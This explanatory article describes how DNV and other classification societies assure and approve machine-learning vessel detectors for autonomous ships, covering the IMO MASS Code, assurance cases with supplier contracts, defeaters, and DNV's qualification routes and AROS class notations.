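# How classification and assurance bodies such as DNV test AI in ships and other safety-critical systems

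## What classification societies do, and why a trained model is hard to approve

A classification society is an organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships and their equipment meet them. DNV of Norway, Bureau Veritas of France, ClassNK of Japan and Korean Register are among the best known. Most of their rules concern hulls, engines and electrical plant, but manufacturers now also bring them cameras and software that detect other vessels. The part that recognises a vessel is usually a model trained on example pictures rather than a program written line by line. The societies' work on such products is a form of assurance, which means producing grounds for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Engineers settled long ago what to claim about a pump and how to test it, but neither question is settled for a trained model.

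### Who decides that a ship is safe

The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, holds the legal power. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for equipment and operation, and that each flag state must ensure its ships meet them. (All four authors work at DNV.) SOLAS also requires type approval of navigation equipment, which means approval of a design that then covers every unit built to it. Many flag states appoint outside bodies to inspect and verify on their behalf. These are called recognised organisations in SOLAS practice and notified bodies in European law on marine equipment.

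A classification society checks a ship against its own rules and assigns it a class. It also checks the ship against the international conventions on behalf of a flag state and issues certificates in that state's name. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees the societies to some extent. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records an audit of 14 recognised organisations, after which one had to submit a plan of corrections. The audit covered rules for ship structures, not software.

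The manufacturer designs, tests and documents the equipment. The owner or operator usually applies for approval of an autonomous ship, states what the ship will do, and must then operate it within those limits. DNV describes itself as a third-party verifier that supports both the flag administration and the applicant. While the international rules remain incomplete, each flag state decides whether to approve the ship. Applicants usually follow an IMO circular on "alternatives and equivalents", which requires them to show that an unusual design is at least as safe as a conventional one.

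Four terms used in this work are easy to confuse. The first two definitions follow IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the new international code for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction.

- Verification is testing and evaluation to show that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development.
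- Validation is testing and evaluation to show that a system is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including abnormal and adverse conditions.
- Certification is the issue of a document by a flag state, or by a body acting for it, confirming that a ship or a product complies with named requirements.
- Classification is a society's own finding that a ship meets the society's own rules.

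A detector can pass verification but fail validation. It may reach the required score on an agreed set of test pictures and still miss boats on the route where the owner uses it.

### The MASS Code and its dates

IMO adopted the Code at a committee session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The Code is not mandatory, and it applies to cargo ships under SOLAS but not to passenger ferries.

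Published dates for the mandatory Code conflict, mostly because writers confuse its adoption with its entry into force. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) say it will become mandatory in 2030, which is the expected year of adoption. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) gives 1 January 2028, from a road map that IMO has since replaced. The 2032 date may also slip. According to IMO's committee report, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and asked for 2036. The working group kept the 2030 target but conceded that 2032 was ambitious. In the meantime, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which states and industry report on their use of the voluntary Code. The working group ran out of time in May to draft a framework for this phase, and the committee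 will return to it in December 2026.

Under the Code, each ship carries a MASS Safety Certificate issued by the flag state or a recognised organisation. Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing (which can include simulation), final approval, and operation. A provisional certificate lets the ship sail for a stated period in a stated area while testing continues. A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible throughout.

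The classification societies' association, IACS, contributed terminology and technical input on several chapters of the Code, according to its position paper (IACS, 2026). IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) proposed definitions meant to support the Code's requirements on verification and validation. The Code does not contain pass marks, so the applicant and the flag state have to agree on the evaluation criteria, with the safety expected of a conventional ship as the basic principle.

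### Keeping a lookout by software

Rule 5 of the collision regulations (COLREG, the 1972 convention that serves as the rules of the road at sea) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. The lookout must use sight, hearing and every other available means suited to the circumstances to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The rule doesn't specify how far away the lookout must notice a boat, how small a boat they must notice, or how many they may miss. Seafarers and courts have managed without such figures because they share a working idea of what a competent lookout does, but a manufacturer needs them to test software.

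The navigation chapter of IMO's Code requires compliance with COLREG and "adequate situational awareness", to be maintained by continuously monitoring all the information necessary for safe navigation, but it sets no detection range or miss rate.

This software is part of an autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. DNV's *AI on Watch*, an account of a student competition that DNV held in March 2025, describes such a system using the robotics sequence "sense, plan, act."

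In the sensing step, the system gathers data from radar, lidar (ranging by laser), cameras and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio service over which ships broadcast their identity and position. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and electronic charts provide the ship's own position and motion and the depth of the water. DNV's list of typical sensors includes no microphone, although Rule 5 mentions hearing. The sensors and the software that interprets them make up the perception system, which DNV's papers call the situational awareness system. In the planning step, the collision avoidance system uses the perception system's output to work out what the regulations require of each vessel and choose a safe manoeuvre. In the acting step, a controller moves the rudder and sets the propulsion, and new sensor data show whether the manoeuvre is working.

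Machine learning is used mainly in the sensing step. An algorithm adjusts a model's internal weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, so no programmer writes the rule for recognising a boat. A detector is a model that takes in an image and, for each object it finds, returns a surrounding box, a class label and normally a confidence score. A tracker is software that links successive detections of the same object and estimates its position, course and speed. The collision avoidance system works from these tracks, not the images, so if the detector misses a kayak and no other sensor picks it up, the system does not account for the kayak when planning a manoeuvre.

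A detector needs to classify objects correctly as well as locate them. For the competition, DNV supplied 464 images from a camera on a Hurtigruten ship, with objects sorted into ten classes. Two of the classes were for sailing boats, one for those under sail and one for those under motor, because COLREG requires different behaviour towards each. A detector that locates a sailing boat but mislabels it can therefore lead the planner to choose the wrong manoeuvre.

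A trained model is probably better suited to perception than to planning. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) argues that, with enough sensor data and good enough algorithms, a computer's picture of its surroundings can in principle reach any desired quality, whereas a planner may depend on what the other ship's officer does. The argument is sound about what is possible in principle, but a classification society still has to find out how good a particular detector is.

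### Why ordinary equipment tests do not carry over

Approval of conventional bridge equipment starts from a written specification. For an integrated navigation system, which combines radar, charts and other aids on one display, an international standard sets the test methods and the required results. A unit that produces those results passes, and other units of the same design should behave in the same way. Murray and colleagues write that approval guarantees the behaviour of regular equipment but cannot guarantee that of a machine-learning model in all possible situations.

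One obstacle is that nobody has a complete specification of "a boat". Murray and colleagues list the lack of an agreed set of maritime object classes and the lack of public benchmark data among the open problems. DNV's ten classes include a supply vessel, a rescue vessel and "unspecified", but no kayak, so whoever labels the pictures has to decide whether a kayak is an open pleasure craft or unspecified. Even with an agreed list of classes, no document could list every variation in how a kayak looks, because its appearance changes with the paddler, the colour of the hull, the waves and the light. In practice the training examples stand in for the specification, and the approver has to judge whether they are complete enough, which an approver rarely has to do with a written requirement.

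Inspecting a trained model does not remove the difficulty of approving it. Under IMO's Code, software should be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes. Murray and colleagues point out that the networks used for object detection are too complex for anyone to read the reason for an output directly from them. Some techniques produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a result, which can show that a model is reacting to a boat's wake instead of its hull. But each map explains only one result on one image and gives little basis for predicting the next result.

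The performance of a detector is also statistical. One successful test of a relay or a valve is fairly strong evidence that it will work again under the same load, but detecting one boat is very little evidence that a detector will find the next. Suppose a detector misses one boat in ten, and a surveyor tests it in ten independent encounters with boats. The probability that it detects all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a poor detector would pass such a trial about one time in three. Larger trials help, but only for conditions like those in the trial. According to Murray and colleagues, one can quantify performance within the domain of the training data, but large uncertainty remains about situations poorly represented in that data. They add that the usual methods assume the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which does not hold in real use.

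Radar also has only some probability of detecting a small boat in a rough sea. But engineers can use the physics of the echo to estimate when radar is likely to miss a boat, and they have no comparable theory for predicting when a neural network will miss a kayak.

When a manufacturer retrains a detector with new pictures of kayaks, the process can alter weights that the model also uses for every other kind of object, so it may get better at detecting kayaks but worse at detecting buoys. Murray and colleagues list tracing such changes as an unsolved problem. They add that a system that keeps learning in service would, after some time at sea, no longer be the one that the society approved, and in 2022 they considered such learning unrealistic for safety-certified vehicles. Ordinary software updates raise a milder form of the problem, since side effects are also hard to predict in complex code.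 Vasanthan and colleagues observe that the current European rules require attention to design changes but do not explicitly demand new software tests. IMO's Code does call for an additional survey after major modifications, and its examples include updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of a software system. The examples do not include a drop in the share of boats detected, but the list is open-ended and a flag state could interpret it to cover such a drop.

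### The operational design domain, and a kayak in low sun

A manufacturer that cannot show that a detector works everywhere can limit its claim to stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as waters, traffic, weather, light and speed, in which a system is meant to work. IMO's definition also includes internal events, such as component failure or degradation. The Code gives each autonomous system its own domain and gives the ship an "operational envelope", which describes what the ship can and cannot do. It also requires each system to be able to detect whether it is within its domain. Murray and colleagues expect such limits to make approval easier, because the system need not handle every situation if it recognises its limits and alerts a human operator in time.

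How well this works depends on the wording. A detector might be approved for a coastal route in "good visibility". One clear evening the ship is heading west with the sun just above the horizon, and there is a kayak in the glare. COLREG ties restricted visibility to fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rain, sandstorms and similar causes. None is present, so on the ordinary reading the system is inside its domain, and if it misses the kayak it has failed at something it was approved to do. But the middle of the camera image may be white, and the other sensors may not make up for it, because a kayak sits low, returns a weak radar echo and normally carries no AIS transmitter.

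The manufacturer could answer that "good visibility" never included glare. The approval then has to exclude glare in terms that software can check, for instance whenever the sun is below a certain height and within a certain angle of the camera's axis. The software can calculate this from the ship's clock, position and heading. When those conditions occur, the system would report that it had left its domain. Under the Code, this need not put the whole ship outside its envelope. If an officer or a remote operator takes over the lookout, the ship is in what the Code calls a degraded state and may continue. If nobody can take over and the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it has to enter a fallback state defined in advance. With this narrower approval, the owner has to provide a human lookout on every clear evening when the ship steers west.

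The same approach does not work for the kayak itself, because a system that fails to detect a kayak cannot tell that the condition "no kayaks present" has been broken. Confidence scores help little, since a detector normally scores only the objects it reports, so a missed kayak gets no score. An approval could keep the ship out of waters where people paddle, but someone would need traffic data to show that kayaks are absent from the waters it allows. Excluding kayaks from the approved conditions would also not release the ship from Rule 5, which makes no exception for small craft. Someone must still show that the detector finds kayaks in all the lighting conditions the approval allows, or put a person on lookout.

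## Building the argument that a system is safe

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. DNV has built its guidance on AI around assurance cases. If a ferry owner wants a camera to keep the lookout, for example, a good test score is not enough. Engineers also have to explain why that score, together with the ferry's stopping distance, the traffic on the route and the behaviour of the other software, makes the crossing safe.

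### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), both at DNV, use the 2019 edition in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. ISO (2025) published a second edition in December 2025. The definition is not limited to safety, so engineers can use the same method for claims about security, privacy or performance.

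A claim is a statement about the system that someone might dispute, for instance that a ferry stops within 13 metres from full speed. Evidence directly supports a claim, as a record of braking trials would. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence and smaller claims to a larger claim. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proving it, such as a limit on the wind during a crossing. The 2022 report *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* gives the standard's definition of an assurance case, under which the case should be an auditable document that makes its assumptions explicit.

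Each step in the argument also needs a stated reason for accepting it, which McGeorge and Glomsrud call the justification. Suppose the braking trials took place in calm water with an empty ferry. They support a claim about daily service only if an engineer can explain why a full load and a following wind would not lengthen the stop by much. McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that the validity of the conclusion is undefined until someone writes that reason down.

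Assurance cases drew much wider interest after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry called for a safety case that the operator would update regularly and after any major change of circumstances.

### DNV's recommended practice

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671) is a 73-page guidance document dated 1 September 2023. DNV gives the full text to subscribers of its rules database. Its public summaries set out the principles and steps below, and research papers by its staff explain the modules and contracts.

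The practice separates an AI component, such as a boat detector, from the AI-enabled system that contains it. According to the summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, one must look at the whole system to understand how a component's accuracy or robustness affects people. This effect depends largely on what DNV calls the component's agency, meaning how much authority it has and how far it acts without human supervision. The same detection software could advise an officer or steer an uncrewed ferry, but the two uses need different assurance cases.

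The summary lists six principles:

- Stakeholder focus means finding out who has an interest in the system and what matters to them.
- Evidence-based argumentation means presenting knowledge about the system as claims with visible support.
- A systems approach looks for behaviour that appears only when components, people and surroundings interact.
- A risk-based approach puts the most effort where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest.
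- Modularity divides the work so that several parties can each assure their own part.
- A lifecycle perspective carries the work on from design through service.

DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article for software teams, describes the process in four steps. The team first defines the assurance basis, which consists of a description of the system, the stakeholders' interests and an initial set of claims. It then plans how to support each claim, gathers the evidence, and evaluates whether the evidence justifies confidence. If it does not, the team changes the system or does more assurance work, then repeats the process.

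The first step is to turn people's concerns into requirements that an engineer can test. In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024), Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues did this for an autonomous passenger ferry. They mapped the people, objects and conditions around the ferry and used the map to list stakeholders. They analysed each stakeholder's needs and worries and, for each phase of the crossing, looked for hazardous situations that could lead to a loss. One resulting requirement was that the ferry must keep a minimum distance from any obstacle by adjusting its speed along a fixed path.

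Some stakeholders never go near the product. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) cites robotaxis that obstructed emergency services, where the person at risk may be a patient several streets away. Stakeholders' interests can also conflict. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a DNV presentation, gives the example of accuracy conflicting with privacy. On a ferry, a sharper camera might detect kayaks earlier but also record the faces of people on the quay. The parties still have to agree on a trade-off, and DNV's process gives them a basis for doing so.

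### Modules and contracts

DNV first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's safe navigation, but failed. McGeorge and Glomsrud report that the argument needed too many nodes with too many dependencies between them. Responsibility was also spread across several companies, which did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other.

The alternative is to give each company its own assurance module, which is what an actor produces by carrying out the process for its own part. A module contains a contract, an argument that the component meets the contract, and the evidence for that argument. The contract, an idea from software engineering, pairs a set of assumptions with one guarantee:

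K = ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G)

A component satisfies K if the guarantee G holds whenever assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold. If any assumption fails, the supplier has not promised that G will hold.

For the ferry, the collision avoidance system assumes that it receives obstacle data of an agreed accuracy, and the perception system guarantees such data. A second kind of module, the refinement module, has to show that the perception supplier's guarantee delivers what the collision avoidance supplier assumes. McGeorge and Glomsrud reduce risk assessment to one question for each kind of module. For a component, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even though every assumption is true, and for a refinement, whether the guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false.

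Under this arrangement, suppliers can keep their designs to themselves and publish only their contracts. When the perception supplier retrains its detector, it has to redo its own module, but the collision avoidance module stays valid if the guarantee still holds. DNV also used contracts to leave out detail. The positioning system that drives the ferry's thrusters is complex, but others had already assured it and it had a service record, so the team could concentrate on how it interacted with the new software.

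The safety argument then depends on the contracts being complete. If the camera and the radar share a power supply and nobody has written that down, each module can be sound and the ferry can still lose both sensors at once. McGeorge and Glomsrud concede that showing the assumptions are complete requires strong knowledge of the technologies used, which comes only from assuring the whole system. They also want a model of which part controls what, because failures caused by interactions between parts would be very hard to find without one.

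In the published ferry contracts, the perception system guarantees "estimated/predicted obstacle state data" within a minimum agreed accuracy, where state data means position, speed, heading and course. This covers a kayak reported in the wrong place but does not clearly cover one the system never reports, because there is no estimated position to check. Glomsrud and colleagues present the contracts as an early iteration. A contract meant for real approval would need a separate term for missed objects.

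### What the 2026 position paper adds

In March 2026 DNV released a position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which it sends out on request. DNV's summary lists four levels that assurance has to cover: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. On a ferry, the component level would concern whether the detector finds kayaks in images, and the system level whether the whole ferry responds in time. The operational context would include the harbour, its weather and its traffic. Governance would include who may release a retrained detector and who is responsible for it. Including governance seems to widen DNV's approach, since the 2023 practice excludes organisations' management systems and work processes.

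The paper's other main point is that assurance has to be continuous. In its announcement, DNV (2026) calls traditional one-time assurance insufficient because models, data and operating conditions change. *AssuranceOps* describes how continuous assurance might work. Developers connect the assurance case to the automated process they use to train, release and monitor models, so that with each new release they have to check which claims still have valid evidence.

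Much of this was already in the 2023 practice. DNV (2023) said that assurance should happen at least as often as the system changes. It also warned that each collected data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. That warning seems overstated for a ship's detector whose weights stay fixed between releases, because recording a new picture does not change the detector. The picture may still show that the original evidence was weaker than people thought.

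### One claim from top to bottom

An argument that a ferry is safe might include the claim that it detects small craft in time to avoid them. "In time" is vague until someone works out the distance at which the ferry must detect them. The contracts in this example are based on Glomsrud and colleagues' ferry example, but the numbers are invented.

The ferry travels at 2.5 metres per second (about 5 knots). It starts braking 5 seconds after reporting a kayak, by which time it has covered 12.5 metres. It then slows by 0.25 metres per second every second, so it takes another 10 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop. A kayak paddling straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 22.5 metres in those 15 seconds. The ferry must still be 20 metres from the kayak when it stops, and the perception system may misjudge the kayak's distance by 2.5 metres. The ferry must therefore report the kayak when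 it is at least 12.5 + 12.5 + 22.5 + 20 + 2.5 = 70 metres away.

The top claim now divides into five smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Responsible party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The perception system reports every kayak before it comes within 70 metres | Perception supplier | Trials with kayaks in all permitted light and weather; tests on recorded pictures |
| Reported distance is wrong by at most 2.5 metres | Perception supplier | Kayaks carrying satellite positioning, compared with the system's tracks |
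| Braking starts within 5 seconds of a report | Collision avoidance supplier | Simulated crossings; timing tests on the ferry's own computers |
| The ferry stops within 12.5 metres of starting to brake | Supplier of the positioning system | Braking trials with a full load and a following wind; service records |
| The route, speed limit and minimum distance are set correctly | Ferry operator | A check of the settings before service |

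The sum above is the argument that joins them, and ordinary mechanics justifies it. McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend building a case this way, by relying on an established theory, explaining why it applies, and keeping its details out of the argument.

Most of the evidence in the table is observational, which means it comes from tests, simulations and operating data. Glomsrud and colleagues add two other types. Insight evidence is about how the component works internally, such as an analysis of how many pixels a kayak fills at 70 metres. Circumstantial evidence is about the developer's knowledge and ability. An experienced developer is more likely to produce good software, but experience alone would be weak support for a claim about kayaks at 70 metres.

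The first sub-claim is the hardest to support. Suppose the trials show that the perception system reports 95 out of 100 kayaks by the time they are 70 metres away, and 99 out of 100 by 51 metres. The claim that it reports every kayak in time is then false, and the guarantee no longer matches what the collision avoidance system assumes. The perception supplier could improve its product, or the operator could slow the ferry to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, the same calculation gives a required detection distance of 51 metres, but the crossing takes two-thirds longer. McGeorge and Glomsrud regard such negotiation between suppliers as key to managing risk in complex systems. Even at the lower speed, the system reports one kayak in a hundred too late, so the top claim has to state a probability.

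The assumption about the kayak's speed is the most likely to fail. The perception contract assumes certain properties and behaviours of the obstacles at the location, including that small craft approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second. But a shop near the quay might start renting out electric surfboards that do 8 metres per second. If a board heading for the ferry is 70 metres away when the system reports it, the gap will be 17.5 metres five seconds later, as the ferry starts to brake. That is already less than the minimum, even though all five sub-claims could still be true. Writing the assumption down would not prevent this, but it would give someone a specific thing to watch for in the harbour. The published ferry case did not yet include the list of assumptions about the environment for the ferry as a whole.

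### Writing the case one already believes

A manufacturer that writes an assurance case usually believes in its product, and may collect only the evidence that supports that belief. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding weaknesses in assurance cases, cites the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft as an example of what can happen when people try only to prove that a system is safe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that unstated assumptions can produce false confidence if reviewers overlook them.

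The usual remedy is independent review. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and all of them used some kind of review. Only five described going through the argument step by step, and one thought people rely too much on peer review.

A more demanding remedy is to search for defeaters, stated reasons to doubt a claim or its support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that the system reports five kayaks paddling close together as one object. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing it to be false, for example that all the kayaks in the trials were bright orange. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, an argument that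 the system is unsafe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt, its source and every part of the case it affects. Testing only with orange kayaks, for instance, weakens the evidence for both detection and distance.

Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. One said that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product, but when it first tried defeaters it found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, about 12 of which could not be fixed easily. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, but it is fairly good evidence that an ordinary safety case can miss a lot.

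The method has no clear stopping point, as the practitioners themselves complained. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under the Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020), a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But the team can apply this rule only to doubts that someone has thought of. Teams can also pad a case with easy doubts and then resolve them. Diemert and colleagues note that people can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which might raise confidence artificially.

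Independence is another difficulty. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud, the 2023 practice sets explicit requirements for the objectivity of knowledge, and they list conflicts of interest among the threats to it. But DNV sells assurance services, and it writes in its summary of the practice that such tools will almost certainly create opportunities for those services. The ferry study comes from DNV, a Norwegian university and Zeabuz, a company that develops autonomous ferry technology. DNV also notes that the British government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* includes the practice, but DSIT, which publishes the portfolio, states that inclusion is not an endorsement. Review and defeaters reduce the bias considerably when people with no stake in the answer do the work, but no outside study yet shows how well they work on DNV's cases.

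### How much evidence is enough

The second objection is that DNV's framework doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. McGeorge and Glomsrud consider a case acceptable if it gives "sufficiently strong and objective backing" to the guarantee, where "strong" means that the knowledge is objective, relevant and plentiful enough to justify confidence. This is close to circular, because it defines enough evidence as the amount that justifies confidence.

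Several published methods calculate confidence in a safety argument by giving each piece of evidence a number and combining the numbers up to the top claim. The results depend heavily on the inputs. If a claim rests on five independent sub-claims and an analyst is 95% sure of each, the combined figure is 0.95^5, or 77%. At 90% each it falls to 59%, and few people could defend choosing one input over the other. The methods also take a lot of work. Diemert and colleagues cite one that needs four numbers for each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. They also mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes, which would need at least 1,500 numbers with this method.

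Thirteen of their 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of such methods, and only two had used one on a real system. One participant imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Diemert and colleagues also report that two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples and had minimal success or got implausible results.

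McGeorge and Glomsrud reject numerical confidence too, because nobody has an objective way to assign the probabilities. They also reject fixed schemes that prescribe a level of rigour for each level of risk, arguing that technology now changes too fast for past experience to justify them. They prefer to judge each step of the argument directly, and suggest using three-valued logic to trace confidence through a large case.

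This is a reasonable answer about confidence in the argument, but it does not settle what the system itself must achieve. "The system reports at least 99 kayaks in 100 by 51 metres" is a claim about the ferry, and trials can support or refute it whatever anyone thinks of subjective probabilities. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that a guarantee must include its uncertainty. They want engineers to use a model of the system, separate from the assurance argument, to calculate how component errors affect the whole ferry. Glomsrud and colleagues likewise say that a guarantee must be exact and quantitative before anyone can test it, yet their contracts specify only "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy". The method shows where the missing figure belongs and which companies depend on it, but the parties still have to choose it. Without that figure, the surveyor has no basis for refusing a detector that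 finds 90 kayaks in 100.

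## Routes to approval and what each certificate says

An assurance case helps a manufacturer only if someone with authority accepts it. For ships that go beyond the existing rules, DNV handles acceptance through its guideline DNV-CG-0264, first published in September 2018. *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) is the second edition, and DNV has since revised it to include lessons from its projects. The guideline builds on the IMO circular on alternatives and equivalents and keeps the circular's test of equivalent safety.

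The 2021 edition covers four kinds of operation. Three move an officer's watch from the bridge or engine room to a control centre ashore. The other keeps the officer on the bridge and adds decision support, which may take over tasks the crew normally do, such as lookout. A camera that detects boats can therefore enter the approval process even if the ship will still have a crew.

### Concept qualification

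The guideline has one process for a vessel and its operation, and another for a single technology. DNV uses the first, called concept qualification, when an idea challenges current regulations and needs the flag state's explicit approval. The 2021 edition was written with rules on minimum crew in mind.

DNV's public summary names the documents DNV assesses but does not number the stages. The table lists the documents in the order a project would normally produce them, with the question each must answer.

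| Stage | What the applicant submits | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the operation | Concept of operations: what the ship will do, where, and who controls it | Does the idea need the flag state's explicit approval? |
| Set the principles | Safety, design and maintenance philosophies | Do they deal with the risks that the new idea brings? |
| Plan the evidence | Verification and validation strategies | Would the planned tests be enough to show equivalent safety? |
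| Examine the technology | Results of system qualification | Do the systems suit this operation? |
| Test | Test reports | Is the ship at least as safe as a conventional one? |
| Approve | The complete file, with DNV's assessment | Does the flag state accept it? |

DNV checks and advises, but says the flag state gives final approval. Flag states are not always involved with small craft. When they are not, DNV helps the owner compare the craft's safety with that of others of the same size and use.

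DNV can also evaluate the safety of a pilot phase separately, because some owners and suppliers do not know what they are going to do until they have "tried and failed a bit", as the engineer Are Jørgensen explains in DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. A separate evaluation probably suits trained models well, because a supplier often needs pictures from the route and cannot collect them until the ship sails there.

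A Statement of Compliance confirms that an operation follows the guideline. According to Offshore Energy, the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity received the first one for the remotely supported operation of its Armada 78 survey vessels.

When part of the crew works ashore, the risk analysis has to include them and the link to the ship. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) points out that present methods treat the control centre as one of the ship's functions, so an operator that connects several ships to one centre may have to analyse much the same hazards several times. The paper proposes a database of hazards that applicants could reuse, though this is still only a concept. It also cites a review of hazard-analysis studies in which only one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, had explicitly considered communication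 between ship and shore. That method looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

### System qualification

A supplier can start the approval process for a new detector without having a ship to install it on. DNV offers system qualification to companies that want to prove that a technology can safely perform its functions, including existing technology in a new use. Approval guidelines published on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl define a new technology as one with no documented track record in a given field of application. Under that definition, a detector used for years on lorries would count as new when first used on a ferry.

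The process examines safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability. It can lead to type approval if the supplier goes through it independently of any ship, or to product certification if it is part of a concept qualification. Product certification concerns the technology used in that particular concept.

An older DNV page calls this process technology qualification, which is also the name of a general DNV method, DNV-RP-A203. DNV (2019) describes the aim of that method as a traceable path from a technology's functions and targets, through the ways it can fail, to the evidence. A flyer that DNV produced for the oil and gas industry lists the activities. System qualification for ships need not match them step for step, but they show what such a process involves:

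1. The team divides the technology into elements and rates how mature each one is. For a boat detector, the camera housing may be ordinary equipment and the trained model the only immature part.
2. It assesses the risks of each element, in workshops or with a table of failure modes, their effects and how serious they are.
3. It sets acceptance criteria, the measurable results that the technology must reach.
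4. It collects evidence from technical analysis, reliability analysis, laboratory tests and models of how failures arise.
5. It assesses performance. If the result is good enough, the technology counts as qualified and can go on to certification and use.

Setting the criteria before collecting the evidence stops a supplier from choosing a pass mark that its product has already reached, but someone in the project still has to supply the pass mark.

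Listing the failure modes is also harder for a detector than for a valve. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and an experienced engineer can write a fairly complete list. A detector can miss a kayak even when all its parts are working as designed. "Misses small craft" is too broad to test, and there are an unknown number of narrower entries, such as "misses a dark hull against dark water at dusk". DNV wants the failure modes to be "relevant and complete", but nobody can yet show that a list for a trained model is complete.

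### How to read an AROS notation

A class notation is a code in a ship's class record showing that the ship meets an additional set of rules. DNV's notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) have been available since 1 January 2025. According to Neurohr and colleagues, they form a chapter of DNV's ship rules (Part 6, Chapter 12), and each notation combines a function with qualifiers for the mode of operation and the place of control. DNV gives the options:

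| Part of the code | Options |
|---|---|
| Function | Navigation, engineering, operations, safety |
| Mode | Remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy, full autonomy |
| Place of control | On board, off the ship, hybrid |

DNV gives the example AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC). NAV stands for navigation, and DS for decision support, in which the system analyses information and offers advice that the operator may follow or ignore. SA stands for supervised autonomy, in which the system acts without waiting for permission while a person sees what it is about to do and can stop it. HC stands for hybrid control, which combines control on board with control from elsewhere. Neurohr and colleagues describe one mode for each notation, but this example contains two, DS and SA, so a ship can evidently have more than one mode.

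The difference between decision support (DS) and supervised autonomy (SA) matters if the camera misses a kayak. Under DS, the officer is still navigating and may see the kayak through the window. Under SA, the supervisor watches the system's planned actions, and the display shows the ship continuing straight ahead, as it would on empty water. The supervisor can override the system at any time but has no prompt to do so. A surveyor should therefore want stronger evidence about missed objects for SA than for DS, even if the camera and detector are identical.

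To obtain a notation, the applicant follows the risk-based process in the guideline and meets a set of functional requirements. Mariah Kurtinaitis Joukes, a DNV engineer, gives two general examples. The ship must be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. Neither includes a figure for how well the ship must do this.

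The code also leaves out the operational design domain, such as the waters, weather and light in which the system is approved to operate. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, all from DNV, write that the notations and qualifiers turn general ideas about autonomy into clear descriptions of operational design domains, among other things. But two ships could both have AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) while one was approved for a sheltered fjord in daylight and the other for a busy strait at night. A reader would have to check the documents behind the notation to tell them apart.

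### What the different documents cover

Approvals, qualifications and certificates differ in what the classification society examined and how much testing they are based on. Press releases often use "approved", "qualified" and "certified" interchangeably.

| Document | What the society examines | Testing | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in Principle | A design, within a stated scope | Possibly none | That the finished product works, or that any ship may use it |
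| Technology or system qualification | A technology's functions, risks and evidence | Analysis and tests chosen to address the risks | That the results hold outside the stated limits |
| Type approval | A design, independently of any one ship | Tests against the requirements for that type | That the equipment suits a particular ship or route |
| Class notation | A ship against the society's own rules | Tests of the ship and its systems | That a flag state accepts the operation |

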